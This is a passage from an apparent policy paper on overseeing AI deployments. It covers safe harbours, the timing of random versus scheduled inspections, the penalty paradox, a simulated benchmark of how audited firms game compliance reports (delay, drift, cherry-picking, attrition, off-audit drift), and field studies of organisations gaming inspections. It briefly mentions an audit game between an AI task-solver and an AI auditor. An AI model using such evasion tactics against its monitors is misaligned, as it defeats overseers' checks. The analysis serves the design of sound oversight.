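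In theory, this combines the advantages of rules and standards. A small deployer gets a list to follow, the yearly assessment is easy to check, and the 90-day trigger addresses at least some of the mismatch that arises when a system changes. The duty of care still covers cases that the list misses. The presumption was rebuttable, so the state's Attorney General could still win by showing that a company with perfect paperwork had been careless.

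The trouble with a safe harbour is its effect on a company's budget. Suppose a hospital under a plain duty of care expects to lose $50,000 a year on average in penalties and damages. For $30,000 a year, it could run planted-error tests and retrain the nurses who fail them, which would cut that expected loss to $10,000. The $40,000 saved is more than the programme costs, so it is worth buying.

Now suppose the law adds a safe harbour. A list of documents costing $15,000 reduces the expected loss to $10,000, whether or not the nurses catch any errors, so the hospital buys the documents. The tests would still cost $30,000 but could save at most $10,000, so a hospital that looks only at its legal costs drops them and just completes the checklist, even though the law still requires "reasonable care".

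That is the pessimistic case. The steps listed in the safe harbour may still do some good, and a clinic that would otherwise have done nothing might learn something from writing its first impact assessment. Much depends on what the safe harbour requires. If it required test results and not just a description of the oversight process, the hospital would have to run the tests to get the protection.

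Making the presumption rebuttable helps only to a limited extent. To rebut it, the Attorney General needs evidence that a company was careless despite its documents, and outsiders rarely have such evidence. They may get it from internal emails or a whistleblower after a serious failure, but until then a rebuttable presumption probably works much like one that can't be rebutted.

In May 2026 Colorado passed SB 26-189, which dropped both the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments before they had taken effect. So the best-known American attempt to combine a standard with a rule left no record of whether deployers would have used the assessments to find discrimination or just filed them. The repeal suggests that a mixed law can be hard to keep in place, but it isn't evidence that the design fails.

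Under California's SB 813 and AB 1405, a company can choose to have an audit, which can reduce its liability. This improves on Colorado's similar arrangement in one respect, because an outsider examines the company instead of the company only assessing itself. But a voluntary scheme will mostly attract companies that expect to pass. Those with the weakest oversight can stay away and face the same liability as before, which may not be much of a threat when the harm is hard to prove. Illinois avoids this problem by making the audit compulsory.

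The value of a voluntary audit also depends on what the auditor examines. If she checks only whether the company has an oversight policy, the reduction in liability again rewards paperwork. Measuring how many errors the overseers catch would tie the reduction more closely to what the law was meant to achieve. Companies that can choose their auditors have a reason to prefer cheaper, more lenient ones, unless someone sets a minimum standard for audits.

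In *Making tax law more certain*, John Braithwaite, one of the two nursing-home researchers, accepts that plain rules work well in simple, stable areas. For complex, changing areas, he recommends a binding principle, including a general ban on avoidance, with sets of rules for the most common transactions. The rules only illustrate the principle, and if the two conflict, the principle applies. A company that follows the rules in a way that defeats their purpose therefore breaks the law, whereas a safe harbour would usually protect it.

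For the hospital, this would mean a binding duty of effective oversight, with the Monday review as an example of how to meet it for an ordinary triage tool. The department head who picked only sprained ankles and the hospital that waited six days after an update could no longer use the 50 forms as a defense. An honest clinic would still have a worked example to copy, but it could never be quite sure that copying it was enough. The proposal also relies on judges to treat the principle, not the example, as binding, and the paper discusses what to do when they go back to their habit of putting the rules first.

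## Models of when to check: predictable, random and triggered

Someone still has to decide when to check compliance with a binding duty of effective oversight. Suppose a regulator can audit a hospital in only four months of each year, and each audit detects any lapse in oversight during that month but none in other months. If the hospital knows the dates, it can neglect oversight of its triage tool for the other eight months without the regulator finding out.

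Now suppose the regulator draws the four months at random and keeps them secret. There are 495 ways to pick 4 months out of 12. A hospital that lapses in eight months escapes in only one of those draws, when all four audits fall in its four good months. A hospital that lapses in just one month escapes in 330 of them, or two-thirds. Secret random audits are therefore very likely to catch habitual neglect but often miss an occasional lapse.

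A fine can make up for this. If a month's lapse saves the hospital $10,000 and the regulator finds it one time in three, the expected fine exceeds the saving only when the fine is above $10,000 ÷ 1/3 = $30,000. But this works only if the hospital pays for each lapse that the auditors find. With one flat fine for the whole year, the amount needed keeps rising:

| Months with a lapse | Chance of escaping all four audits | Saving | Flat yearly fine needed to deter it |
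|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | 42.4% | $20,000 | about $34,700 |
| 4 | 14.1% | $40,000 | about $46,600 |
| 8 | 0.2% | $80,000 | about $80,200 |
| 12 | 0% | $120,000 | $120,000 |

A flat fine of $35,000 would deter one or two lapses, but a hospital that lapsed every month for a year would save $120,000 and pay $35,000. If it pays $35,000 for each lapse found, every month it lapses adds about $11,700 to its expected fines and saves it $10,000.

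Real audits also miss things. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general condition for compliance as *k* < *ρ*(*F* + *L*), where *k* is the company's cost of complying, *ρ* is the chance of detection, *F* is the fine and *L* is the company's other losses. In the paper's example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control 80% of the time. The chance of catching a particular deficient control is 0.4 × 0.8 = 32% in one audit, and 1 − 0.68^3 = 69% over three yearly audits. The paper concludes from this that the length of the audit cycle matters less than the detection rate within it. With these numbers that seems doubtful, because an auditor who noticed every deficiency in the inspected controls would raise the yearly chance only from 32% to 40%, while a second audit each year would raise it to 54%. The conclusion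 is more convincing for human oversight, where an auditor who only reads the files may notice very little.

By the same condition, if the chance of discovery is one in three, the $1 million maximum fine under California's frontier AI law deters only lapses worth less than about $333,000 to the developer. Bad publicity or other losses would raise that threshold.

With a fixed quota of random audits, the hospital also knows after the fourth audit that it is safe until January. In 70 of the 495 possible draws, all four audits fall in the first eight months, so about one year in seven ends with at least four months without an audit. The regulator can instead roll a die every month and audit on a 1 or a 2. This still averages four audits a year, but the chance of an audit next month is always one in three, whatever has happened so far. Economists call this a constant hazard rate. The drawback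 is that the workload varies, with two audits in some years and six in others.

### What the inspector wants from a visit

In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) work out when such randomness is worth having. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random over time, and the firm's private effort makes high quality more likely. Customers can't see quality, so the firm's earnings depend on its reputation, meaning how likely the public thinks it is that quality is high. An inspection costs the regulator money and publicly reveals the firm's current quality without error. There are no fines. The regulator wants the firm to make full effort at all times and commits to an inspection plan in advance.

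Effort today pays off only if quality is still high when the inspector arrives. A distant inspection therefore motivates the firm less than a near one, both because later income is worth less and because quality may have changed by then anyway. If *T* is the time until the next inspection, *r* the interest rate, *λ* the rate at which quality changes and *k* the cost of effort, the firm keeps working as long as, at every moment,

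E[e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*)] ≥ *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*.

The left side measures how near the next inspection is on average, and the right side is how near it has to be. One of the paper's charts uses *r* = 0.1, *λ* = 1 and *k* = 0.2, which makes the right side 0.22. With time measured in years, the regulator has to inspect every 1.4 years if the firm knows the dates. If inspections are random with a constant hazard rate, one every 3.2 years on average is enough, which is fewer than half as many.

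A known schedule needs more inspections than random checks with a constant hazard rate. The firm's motivation is weakest just after a visit, when the next one is furthest away, so the regulator has to set the interval short enough to keep the firm working then. As the next visit approaches, the firm has more reason to work than it needs, and the regulator pays for that excess through more frequent inspections. A constant hazard rate gives the firm just enough reason to work all the time.

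Periodic reviews are best when the regulator instead mainly wants information, for instance to steer children towards better schools. An inspection the day after another one reveals almost nothing new, so it is best to let some uncertainty build up and then inspect for certain.

If a fault appears in the hospital's tool at a random moment and a weekly check always finds it, the fault goes undetected for 3.5 days on average. When nobody is trying to dodge the check, random checks at the same average rate double that delay to 7 days, because the gaps vary in length and a fault is more likely to begin in a long gap than in a short one.

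If the regulator cares about both information and incentives, the best plan can combine fixed and random timing. After each inspection, the regulator leaves the firm alone for a fixed period. When that period ends, it inspects the firm immediately with some probability, and otherwise inspects it at random with a constant hazard rate. Varas and colleagues point out that a regulator with many firms can do this with two lists. Recently inspected firms wait on the first list for the fixed period. The regulator then inspects some of them and moves the rest to the second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

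In this model, fixed dates are better when inspections are cheap, because a regulator who wants information will then inspect often enough to give the firm reason to work anyway. Random dates are better when effort is costly, or when quality changes so fast that a firm can improve just before a scheduled visit and let things slide afterwards.

### Breakthroughs, breakdowns and trial periods

The best timing also depends on the work. According to a result summarised in *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024), if a regulator can commit to a plan, predictable inspections give the best incentives when a worker has to achieve a breakthrough, and random ones when the worker has to avoid a breakdown.

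The reason is that shirking changes how long the worker can expect the project to last. A researcher who shirks delays the discovery and prolongs the project, so even a distant inspection can deter him. A guard who shirks makes an accident more likely, and the accident may end the project before the inspector comes. A distant inspection therefore does little to deter the guard, and he has to face some chance of inspection every day. That chance can vary from day to day. If shirking leaves evidence only some of the time, two inspections in quick succession are partly wasted, so the inspector should space them out.

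Some AI projects have a fixed end, such as a one-year trial of a triage tool. In *Midterm Review*, Cetemen, Kim and colleagues (2026) study when to hold a single review in such a project if the client can pay only a limited amount for good work. The review helps because the client can grant or withhold the rest of the contract as a reward. A very early review does harm because there is too little work to judge. A late review gives better information but leaves less of the contract to offer. They find that a random date can help here too, by easing this trade-off.

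### Whether the inspector turns up

Most of these results assume that the regulator sticks to its plan. But inspections cost money, and if the plan works, inspectors usually find nothing, so the regulator has an ongoing incentive to skip them.

Achim and Knoepfle drop the assumption. In their model, the firm always knows whether it is complying and reports this to the regulator, who can inspect and impose fines. In the best arrangement without commitment, a firm that reports compliance pays nothing and is inspected at fixed intervals. A firm that reports a breach pays a lump sum, then a running fine until it has fixed the problem, and isn't inspected in the meantime. The lump sum is smaller for a breach reported early, so the firm doesn't gain by hiding the breach and hoping to fix it before the next inspection.

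Fixed dates are best here because the regulator can't commit to an inspection plan. If an inspection is due on 1 March and nobody comes, the firm sees at once that the regulator has stopped paying attention, and it stops making an effort. The regulator knows this, so it turns up. Under a secret random plan, nobody can tell whether the regulator skipped an inspection or the draw never called for one. Self-reporting doesn't explain the advantage of fixed dates, since Achim and Knoepfle show that when the regulator can commit, random inspections are cheaper even though firms still report their own breaches.

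So the main advantage of fixed-interval checks, that a missed date proves a breach, applies to the inspector too.

One proposed way to make random plans credible is to separate planning from inspecting. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the financial regulator BaFin schedules audits and the Bundesbank carries them out, so the body that decides on an inspection saves nothing by cancelling it. Another is to inspect a fixed share of a large group and publish the records, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. Its database covered over 44,000 inspected facilities in one year.

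The second remedy works much better for hospitals than for frontier developers. If a regulator promises to inspect a third of 900 hospitals every year, anyone can check whether it inspected 300. With five developers and a small chance of inspection each month, six months could by chance pass without one, even if the regulator was doing its job. The regulator could instead draw the dates at random in January, leave them in a sealed envelope with a court and publish them in December, which would expose any inspections it had skipped.

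Without commitment, raising fines can also disappoint. Suppose an audit costs the regulator $5,000 and catching a lapse is worth $50,000 to it. It is worth auditing only if the chance of a lapse is at least 10%. The hospital, which saves $10,000 by lapsing, is willing to lapse only if the chance of an audit times the fine is no more than $10,000. The two sides settle where neither gains by changing:

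- with a $30,000 fine, the regulator audits one time in three and the hospital lapses 10% of the time
- with a $60,000 fine, the regulator audits one time in six and the hospital still lapses 10% of the time

Doubling the fine saves the regulator money but doesn't benefit patients. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same paradox in a game between an AI model that solves tasks and another that audits it. Researchers have disputed whether the paradox holds when the parties meet repeatedly or when there are more than two of them. A regulator can avoid the paradox if it is actually bound to its audit plan.

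*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) studies inspectors who cannot impose fines and can only grant or refuse approval, as when a hospital decides whether to keep using a supplier. It finds that every inspection should still be followed by a period without inspections, but the timing of the next one depends on trust. A supplier that has just passed tends to relax, and the hospital inspects at random once trust has fallen far enough. A supplier that has failed may work hard to recover, and the hospital then inspects at a definite time, as soon as success has become likely enough. The paper also finds that cheaper inspections can reduce effort, because checking too often makes the relationship worth less to the supplier, who then has less reason to protect it.

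### Checks that wait for an event

An event trigger can save effort while nothing changes. *Innovation-Based Sampling for New Information* (2026) recounts a formal result by Åström and Bernhardsson on measuring a changing signal. Taking a new reading whenever the signal has moved a set distance from the last one can beat taking readings at regular times, even with the same average number of readings.

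Taking a reading when a quantity has moved by a set amount, rather than at fixed intervals, can cut the average squared error to a third with the same average number of readings. For example, suppose the quantity wanders at random with no trend, so that its variance grows by 1 each day. With a reading every *h* days, the average squared error between readings is *h*/2. With a reading whenever the quantity has moved by √*h* since the last one, readings are still *h* days apart on average, but the average squared error is *h*/6.

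This works because a sensor measures the signal continuously and nobody has a reason to feed it false readings. A hospital could similarly have software track the share of patients in category 4 and call for a human review when that share changes by three percentage points. But if Tuesday's update puts 1 patient in 100 in the wrong category, the share changes by about one point, too little to trigger a review.

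Someone other than the checker often sees the triggering event first. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) covers organisations that use a language model running on a provider's computers. The provider can change the model without any action by the user. The paper argues that evidence from a fairness audit expires whenever the model changes, so an organisation can't certify its system permanently. It recommends using a fixed model version where the provider offers one and recording which model answered each request. It also recommends a new audit when the provider gives notice that it is retiring a model or redirecting requests to another one, or when the model's technical fingerprint changes. Organisations should record their own test set-up too, so that they can tell a change in the model from a change in how they measured it.

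These steps let the hospital notice some updates without relying on the developer's goodwill, but they don't settle whether an update is large enough to matter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns of this problem in reviews of AI developers, where people may disagree about whether a trigger calls for a new review.

Infrequent scheduled checks are therefore a useful backstop for triggered ones. Suppose a monthly check finds every fault, after an average of 15 days, and a trigger catches 80% of faults within one day. With both, the average delay is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 15 = 3.8 days. With the trigger alone, the hospital never finds the other 20%.

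Complaints are a different sort of trigger because the party under inspection has less control over them. In an extension of their model, Varas and colleagues find that bad news about a firm often leads to more frequent inspections, which is how many health and safety inspectors already work.

### Which of these cases AI oversight resembles

An ordinary triage model doesn't change its behaviour when a check is due, so the main reason to check it is to gather information. Automated tests are also cheap to run. Both conditions favour checking at short, fixed intervals, with extra checks triggered by updates.

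The nurse who watches the tool, by contrast, can concentrate when she knows a test is coming and relax the next day, so a supervisor should plant errors on days she can't predict. The two checks shouldn't run on the same timetable, even though both count as "human oversight".

For the hospital as an organisation, most oversight is maintenance meant to prevent harm. Nobody sees when it succeeds, and the hospital can tidy its files quickly. These conditions favour random inspection. The models assume that organisations will change their behaviour before a known date if they benefit from doing so, but field studies are needed to measure how much real organisations do.

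A predictable inspection date is less of a problem if the inspector can examine past activity. In the opening example, each audit covered only its own month, but an auditor who reads a full year of automatic logs covers every month, whatever day she arrives. But if a deployer keeps its logs for only six months, the EU minimum, a yearly inspection can't cover the first half of the year.

Frontier developers do both kinds of work. Inventing a better test for dangerous capabilities resembles the search for a breakthrough, and scheduled milestones suit it. Keeping model weights secure or filters switched on is maintenance. The Illinois audit covers a developer's whole framework once a year, so its value for checking maintenance probably depends on how much of the past year the auditor can reconstruct.

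### Twelve rounds of simulated reporting

In the models above, an audit usually either finds a lapse or finds nothing. In practice, a company may report a figure, and the auditor must judge whether it is too far from the truth. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate this over 12 rounds, which they liken to six years of half-yearly reports under EU law.

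All the data are synthetic. The results show which tricks would get past which audits. They can't show how common gaming is or what a real company would choose to do, because the simulated company has no profits or fines to weigh and doesn't learn.

In each round there is a true figure between 0 and 1. For the hospital, it might be the share of triage proposals that a senior doctor would accept. It starts at 0.5 in most runs and moves slightly at random. The company reports a figure and the number of cases behind it, normally 1,000. Apart from an honest baseline, it has five ways of reporting:

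- **Delay:** it reports the figure from two rounds earlier.
- **Drift:** it adds 0.05 to the truth every time.
- **Cherry-pick:** it makes five noisy estimates and reports the highest.
- **Attrition:** when the true figure is below 0.40, it reports on only 100 cases and adds 0.05.
- **Off-audit drift:** it tells the truth in rounds that it knows the auditor will check and adds 0.05 in all the others.

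The auditor has five policies. She can audit only the sixth round, or every third round. She can draw four rounds at random, but in the main experiment the company learns which ones. She can audit every third round and also flag any report based on fewer than 500 cases. Or she can start with the fifth and ninth rounds and switch to auditing every round after she sees a gap above 0.04.

In an audited round she knows the true figure *m* exactly. If the company reports *m̂* from *n* cases, she flags the report when

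|*m̂* − *m*| > *ε* + 1.96 × √(*m̂*(1 − *m̂*)/*n*).

The tolerance *ε* is zero in the main runs. The rest is the usual 95% margin of error, which allows for chance variation in a sample. The results below are averages over 30 runs, and a run without a flag counts as 12.

| Rounds before the first flag | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, known | Every third round, at least 500 cases | More audits after suspicion |
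|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Attrition (true figure starts at 0.30) | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

Burnat and Davidson prove that a moderate misstatement can go undetected in two ways if the auditor checks on a fixed schedule and uses this formula as the only test. It can be confined to rounds that the auditor skips, or it can rest on so few cases that the margin of error hides it.

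The second route works because the threshold rises as the number of cases falls. For a reported figure of 0.5 based on 1,000 cases, the threshold is 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000) = 0.031, so the auditor flags an overstatement of 0.05. With 100 cases the threshold is 0.098, and the same overstatement passes. Auditing every round wouldn't help, because each report would pass for the same reason. The hospital's Monday sample of 50 has a threshold of about 0.139, so a report of 50% agreement could be almost 14 percentage points too high without being flagged.

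Attrition also changes whom the false figure affects. Burnat and Davidson weight each misstatement by the number of people it concerns. Under periodic audits, drift produces a weighted total of 400 in the unaudited rounds, all of it for people the report covers. Under attrition, the total for people in the report falls to 39, but there is a second total of 534 for people the company left out. Burnat and Davidson warn against adding the two totals together or treating either as a measure of harm.

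A minimum sample size closes this route. At 500 cases the threshold is 0.044, low enough to flag a gap of 0.05, and by the same formula about 385 cases would be enough. The auditor catches attrition at her first audit by counting the cases. However, she would also flag an honest clinic that saw only 300 patients. A law with such a minimum would need an exception for small deployers, perhaps letting them pool several periods, and a rule to stop larger deployers from using the exception.

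Extra audits triggered by suspicion fail here. The auditor sees the 0.05 gap at her first audit and starts checking every round, for eight audits in all. She sees the same gap each time but can never flag it, because it stays within the margin for 100 cases.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. When honest companies report from samples of 1,000, the formula wrongly flags about 5% of audited reports. Over four audits, between 16.5% and 19.5% of honest companies receive at least one false flag. Raising the threshold to allow for the number of audits cuts that share to 6.5% or less, but under periodic audits it delays the first flag for cherry-picking from 2.7 rounds to 4.2. A regulator that fines companies on a single flag would need the higher threshold, while one that only asks for an explanation could probably do without it.

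The other way to escape detection depends on knowing the dates. Burnat and Davidson tested this by keeping the four random rounds secret. A company that knew the dates had escaped in every run. When it didn't know them, the auditor caught it in all 30 runs, both when it overstated by 0.05 every time and when it guessed four dates and told the truth only on those. The first flag came after an average of 1.3 rounds for the company that always overstated and 2.1 for the one that guessed.

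The guessing company's result matches the odds for four checks in 12 rounds. It misreports in eight rounds, so it escapes only if it guesses all four checked rounds correctly, a chance of 1 in 495. The simulation didn't include a more cautious company that overstates its figure in only one round. A secret schedule would miss that company two times out of three.

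## Field evidence from inspections in other industries

It is hard to measure how much organisations change their behaviour for an inspection, because the regulator usually has no record of what they do the rest of the time. In a few industries, researchers have found a second source of data that covers this time, such as satellite measurements or payroll records.

### Air monitors that run every sixth day

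The US Clean Air Act limits particulate matter, which includes fine dust and soot. A county that exceeds the limits has to put stricter and more expensive controls on its factories, and it can lose federal approval for road projects. State and local agencies run the monitors themselves. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to fetch and send to a laboratory, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many sites take a reading only every sixth day. It publishes the dates online before the year begins.

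Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used NASA satellite data to measure pollution on the five unmonitored days of each six-day cycle. The sample covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Because a six-day cycle rotates through every day of the week, little besides the monitoring schedule should vary with it. Pollution was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped sharply on the monitored day. Pollution on unmonitored days was 1.6% higher on average, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends.

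Zou ran the same comparison at sites where nobody had a reason to game that calendar, or had less of one:

| Sites | Extra pollution on unmonitored days | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every sixth day | 1.6% | ±0.8 points |
| Reading every third day | 0.3% | ±0.5 points |
| Reading every day (same six-day calendar applied) | −0.1% | ±2.1 points |
| 490 six-day sites, before they closed | 2.1% | ±1.4 points |
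| The same 490 places, after the sites closed | −0.1% | ±1.2 points |

The comparison with sites monitored every day is weaker than it looks, because its margin of error is wide enough to include a gap of 1.6%. The comparison with closed sites is more convincing. Zou also found no gap around more than 800 monitors for hazardous pollutants, most of which follow the six-day calendar but are not tied to a legal limit.

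After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to take readings and hardly changed on other days. So these areas had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days, without polluting more afterward to compensate.

A gap of 1.6% could be enough to hide a violation. The limit for fine particles was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If pollution on the ground followed the satellite's pattern, a county with a true average of 15.1 would record 14.9 and pass. The gap exceeded 7% when the previous month's pollution had been above 15, and there was no gap when pollution was far below the limit. If a 7% gap lasted for three years, a county with a true average of 15.8 would also pass.

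Factories don't usually see last month's monitoring results, but local governments do, and the EPA holds counties responsible for meeting the limits. Zou therefore looked at "Action Days", when local agencies warn of bad air and ask people to drive less. Agencies have some choice about when to issue these warnings. Between 2004 and 2013, they were about 10% more likely to issue one on a monitored day, so the monitoring schedule influenced roughly 100 of the 6,232 warnings.

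This is good evidence that some local governments timed their warnings to suit the monitors, but 100 warnings in ten years are far too few to explain the whole gap. Zou suggests that officials may also have coordinated with local industry, but couldn't observe this directly. The industries in the places with the largest gaps fit the idea. Wood-product plants, which run at about 60% of capacity and can easily shift work by a day, were a strong predictor of a large gap. Power plants weren't, and many of them run around the clock.

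The satellite data have limits. The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 in the morning, and measures the whole column of air above a square 10 kilometres wide, while a ground monitor averages pollution at one point over 24 hours. Some counties had a gap in the opposite direction, which Zou attributes to wind carrying pollution in from elsewhere.

The local agency would have to know even random dates in advance, because it has to send someone to the monitor. More frequent readings look like an easier remedy. By EPA figures from 1993, a site cost about $21,000 a year with readings every sixth day and $41,000 with daily ones, so daily readings at the roughly 600 six-day sites would have cost about $12 million more a year. Even readings every third day seem to remove most of the gap, though Zou still found a gap at three-day sites far from any daily monitor.

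### Monitors that stop recording

Daily monitoring also has a loophole, because states may miss up to 25% of a monitor's scheduled readings each quarter and the EPA ignores the missing days.

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes leading from Fort Lee, New Jersey, onto the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing five days of traffic jams. A pollution monitor at a nearby fire station in Jersey City recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction, and the monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed.

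*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether a Jersey City air monitor tended to stop when officials expected bad air, using the 21 pollution alerts the city issued between 2007 and 2014. The monitor normally produced 88% of its scheduled readings, but on alert days the rate fell by 28 percentage points.

They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties with similar alert programmes. Some of these would look suspicious by chance, so for each monitor they also drew random dates, treated them as alerts, and measured how often a drop as large as the real one turned up. More monitors were suspicious than chance would produce, and they clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county was already breaking the federal limits.

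Mu and colleagues estimated the missing fine-particle readings from nearby monitors and from a model that uses satellite data. At the suspicious monitors, estimated pollution was above 15 micrograms, the level of the annual limit, on 23% of the missing days. At the other monitors, pollution levels were similar on missing and recorded days.

EPA officials offered the innocent explanation that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare them for a spell of high pollution. The data can't rule this out for any single monitor. But maintenance done for that purpose shouldn't so often leave monitors off on the day they were meant to be ready for, and the link with counties already in trouble also counts against the explanation.

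This resembles the attrition strategy in Burnat and Davidson's simulation, in which a company reports on fewer cases when its results are bad. A hospital could do the same with its Monday review by recording "system unavailable" in the weeks after a troublesome update. Allowing some missed checks is reasonable, since staff fall ill and computers crash, but the regulator should look at when checks were missed as well as how many. Mu and colleagues suggest filling the gaps with estimates, so that an agency gains nothing by leaving out a bad day.

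### Choosing whom to inspect

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports disappointing results from a trial of random, more frequent inspections with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Such inspections are a natural response if predictable checks invite gaming.

J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary of the same experiment, describes how researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to extra inspections. Each of the 481 was guaranteed one inspection in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year on average. The other 479 stayed under the usual system, in which officials decided which plants to visit. The treatment more than doubled the number of inspections, but compliance rose only slightly.

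Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting. When officials chose which plants to inspect, they concentrated on the ones they suspected most. Half of all plants got less than one visit a year, while those that officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators, and the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an extra visit.

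In an invented example, 10 of 100 hospitals have dangerous gaps in their AI oversight, and a regulator can afford 20 visits. If it picks hospitals at random, it will reach two of the ten on average. If it targets visits using complaints and incident reports and reaches six, it reaches three times as many on the same budget.

The researchers estimated that in Gujarat, inspections chosen by the regulator would cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from simulations of a model that used key numbers from the experiment and assumed that officials choose inspections to cut pollution as much as possible, given what they know. If some officials were protecting friends or collecting bribes, the model would make their choices look better than they were. The finding that random visits turned up fewer extreme violators doesn't depend on this assumption.

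This isn't evidence for duties of judgment, because the plants had to meet fixed numerical limits under both systems. Only the regulator had discretion, and only over which plants to inspect. Nobody tested what would happen if the law had required plants to keep their emissions "reasonable". A legislature could likewise give every hospital the same Monday clause and still let inspectors focus on the hospitals where they expect trouble.

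This is also consistent with the theory of random inspection, which concerns when to visit a given firm. The regulator can choose the worst plants and still keep the dates secret. It should probably draw a small share of the plants at random too, because Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about who was polluting and seldom visited half of them.

### Auditors whom the audited firm pays

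The Gujarat regulator also received yearly reports from outside auditors, which plants with high pollution potential had been required to submit since 1996. The auditors visited each plant three times a year to take readings. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and officials considered the reports useless for enforcement.

For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) sent independent engineers to take the same readings at the same places as the plants' auditors, usually within a few weeks and without warning. Under the usual system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the pollution limit. For particulate matter, according to J-PAL, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the limit when 59% were, and nearly three-quarters as just below it when only 19% were.

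The low price of audits may explain how this happened. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 to carry out. Some auditors were presumably not taking the readings at all.

The system had several safeguards on paper. The state recertified auditors every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, stopped a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could disqualify anyone who filed a false report.

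The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For about half of them, the researchers changed four things at once:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so a plant couldn't shop around.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

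False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the result holds within those firms, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest people. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants cut theirs most.

Lying must be the main explanation for the original 29%, though real improvement on the day of the audit may explain some of it. Plants knew their audit dates in advance and could have run their filters properly for the visit, but nobody warned them about the recheck. However, plants in the reformed system also knew their audit dates, and most of the false reports there disappeared. The low prices and the cluster of readings just under the limit also suggest that readings were made up.

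The larger problem is that nobody knows which of the four changes caused the results. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could bribe an auditor whom the state had assigned and paid well. A legislature that copied only the cheapest change might gain very little. According to 3ie's *Truth telling third party audits and response*, the Gujarat regulator responded to the findings by starting to change its rules to make audits independent.

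### Hospitals during a surprise visit

In health care, researchers can test whether inspections affect patient outcomes. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects each one unannounced for about a week every 18 to 36 months. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, compared patients admitted during those weeks with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and after. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, their data covered Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012.

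According to figures in Healthcare Dive, 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of other patients, or about one fewer death for every 560 patients. In major teaching hospitals, the rate fell from 6.41% to 5.93%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the drop there was 0.38 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.74), so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate.

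Hospitals admitted no fewer patients in those weeks and kept them just as long, which makes it less likely that they were turning away difficult cases. But nobody knows what staff did differently. *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that preventable pressure ulcers and nonfatal cardiac arrests were as common as usual, and that complications after surgery fell only a little. Anupam Jena, one of the researchers, called the visits "an enormous fire drill" and had thought it quite possible that the distraction would make care worse. In Harvard Medical School's *Under Scrutiny*, he suggests that heightened attention may have changed clinical decisions.

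That explanation is plausible, though the missing mechanism is a good reason for caution. If it's right, the inspection changed behaviour within days even though hospitals didn't know the date. So an unannounced visit prevents preparation, but inspectors would still see a hospital that is more attentive than usual.

### Nursing homes waiting for the inspector

American nursing homes also get unannounced inspections, but at more regular intervals. States have to inspect each home at least every 15 months and about once a year on average. For a long time, homes reported their own staffing, and only for a short period around the inspection. Once the government began to collect daily payroll data, researchers found lower staffing than the homes had reported. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019) reports that staffing also rose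 around each inspection and returned to normal after the inspectors left.

Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, measured how much nursing homes increase staffing around inspections. At the peak, the average home added 10.2 hours of nurses' work and 6.6 hours of assistants' work a day. It also admitted 9% fewer patients and sent 4% more away, mostly temporarily, which further raised the number of staff per patient. Almost all of these changes disappeared the day after the inspection ended. The records of when inspections began are unreliable, so Chen and Dillender can't tell how much of the increase started before the inspectors arrived.

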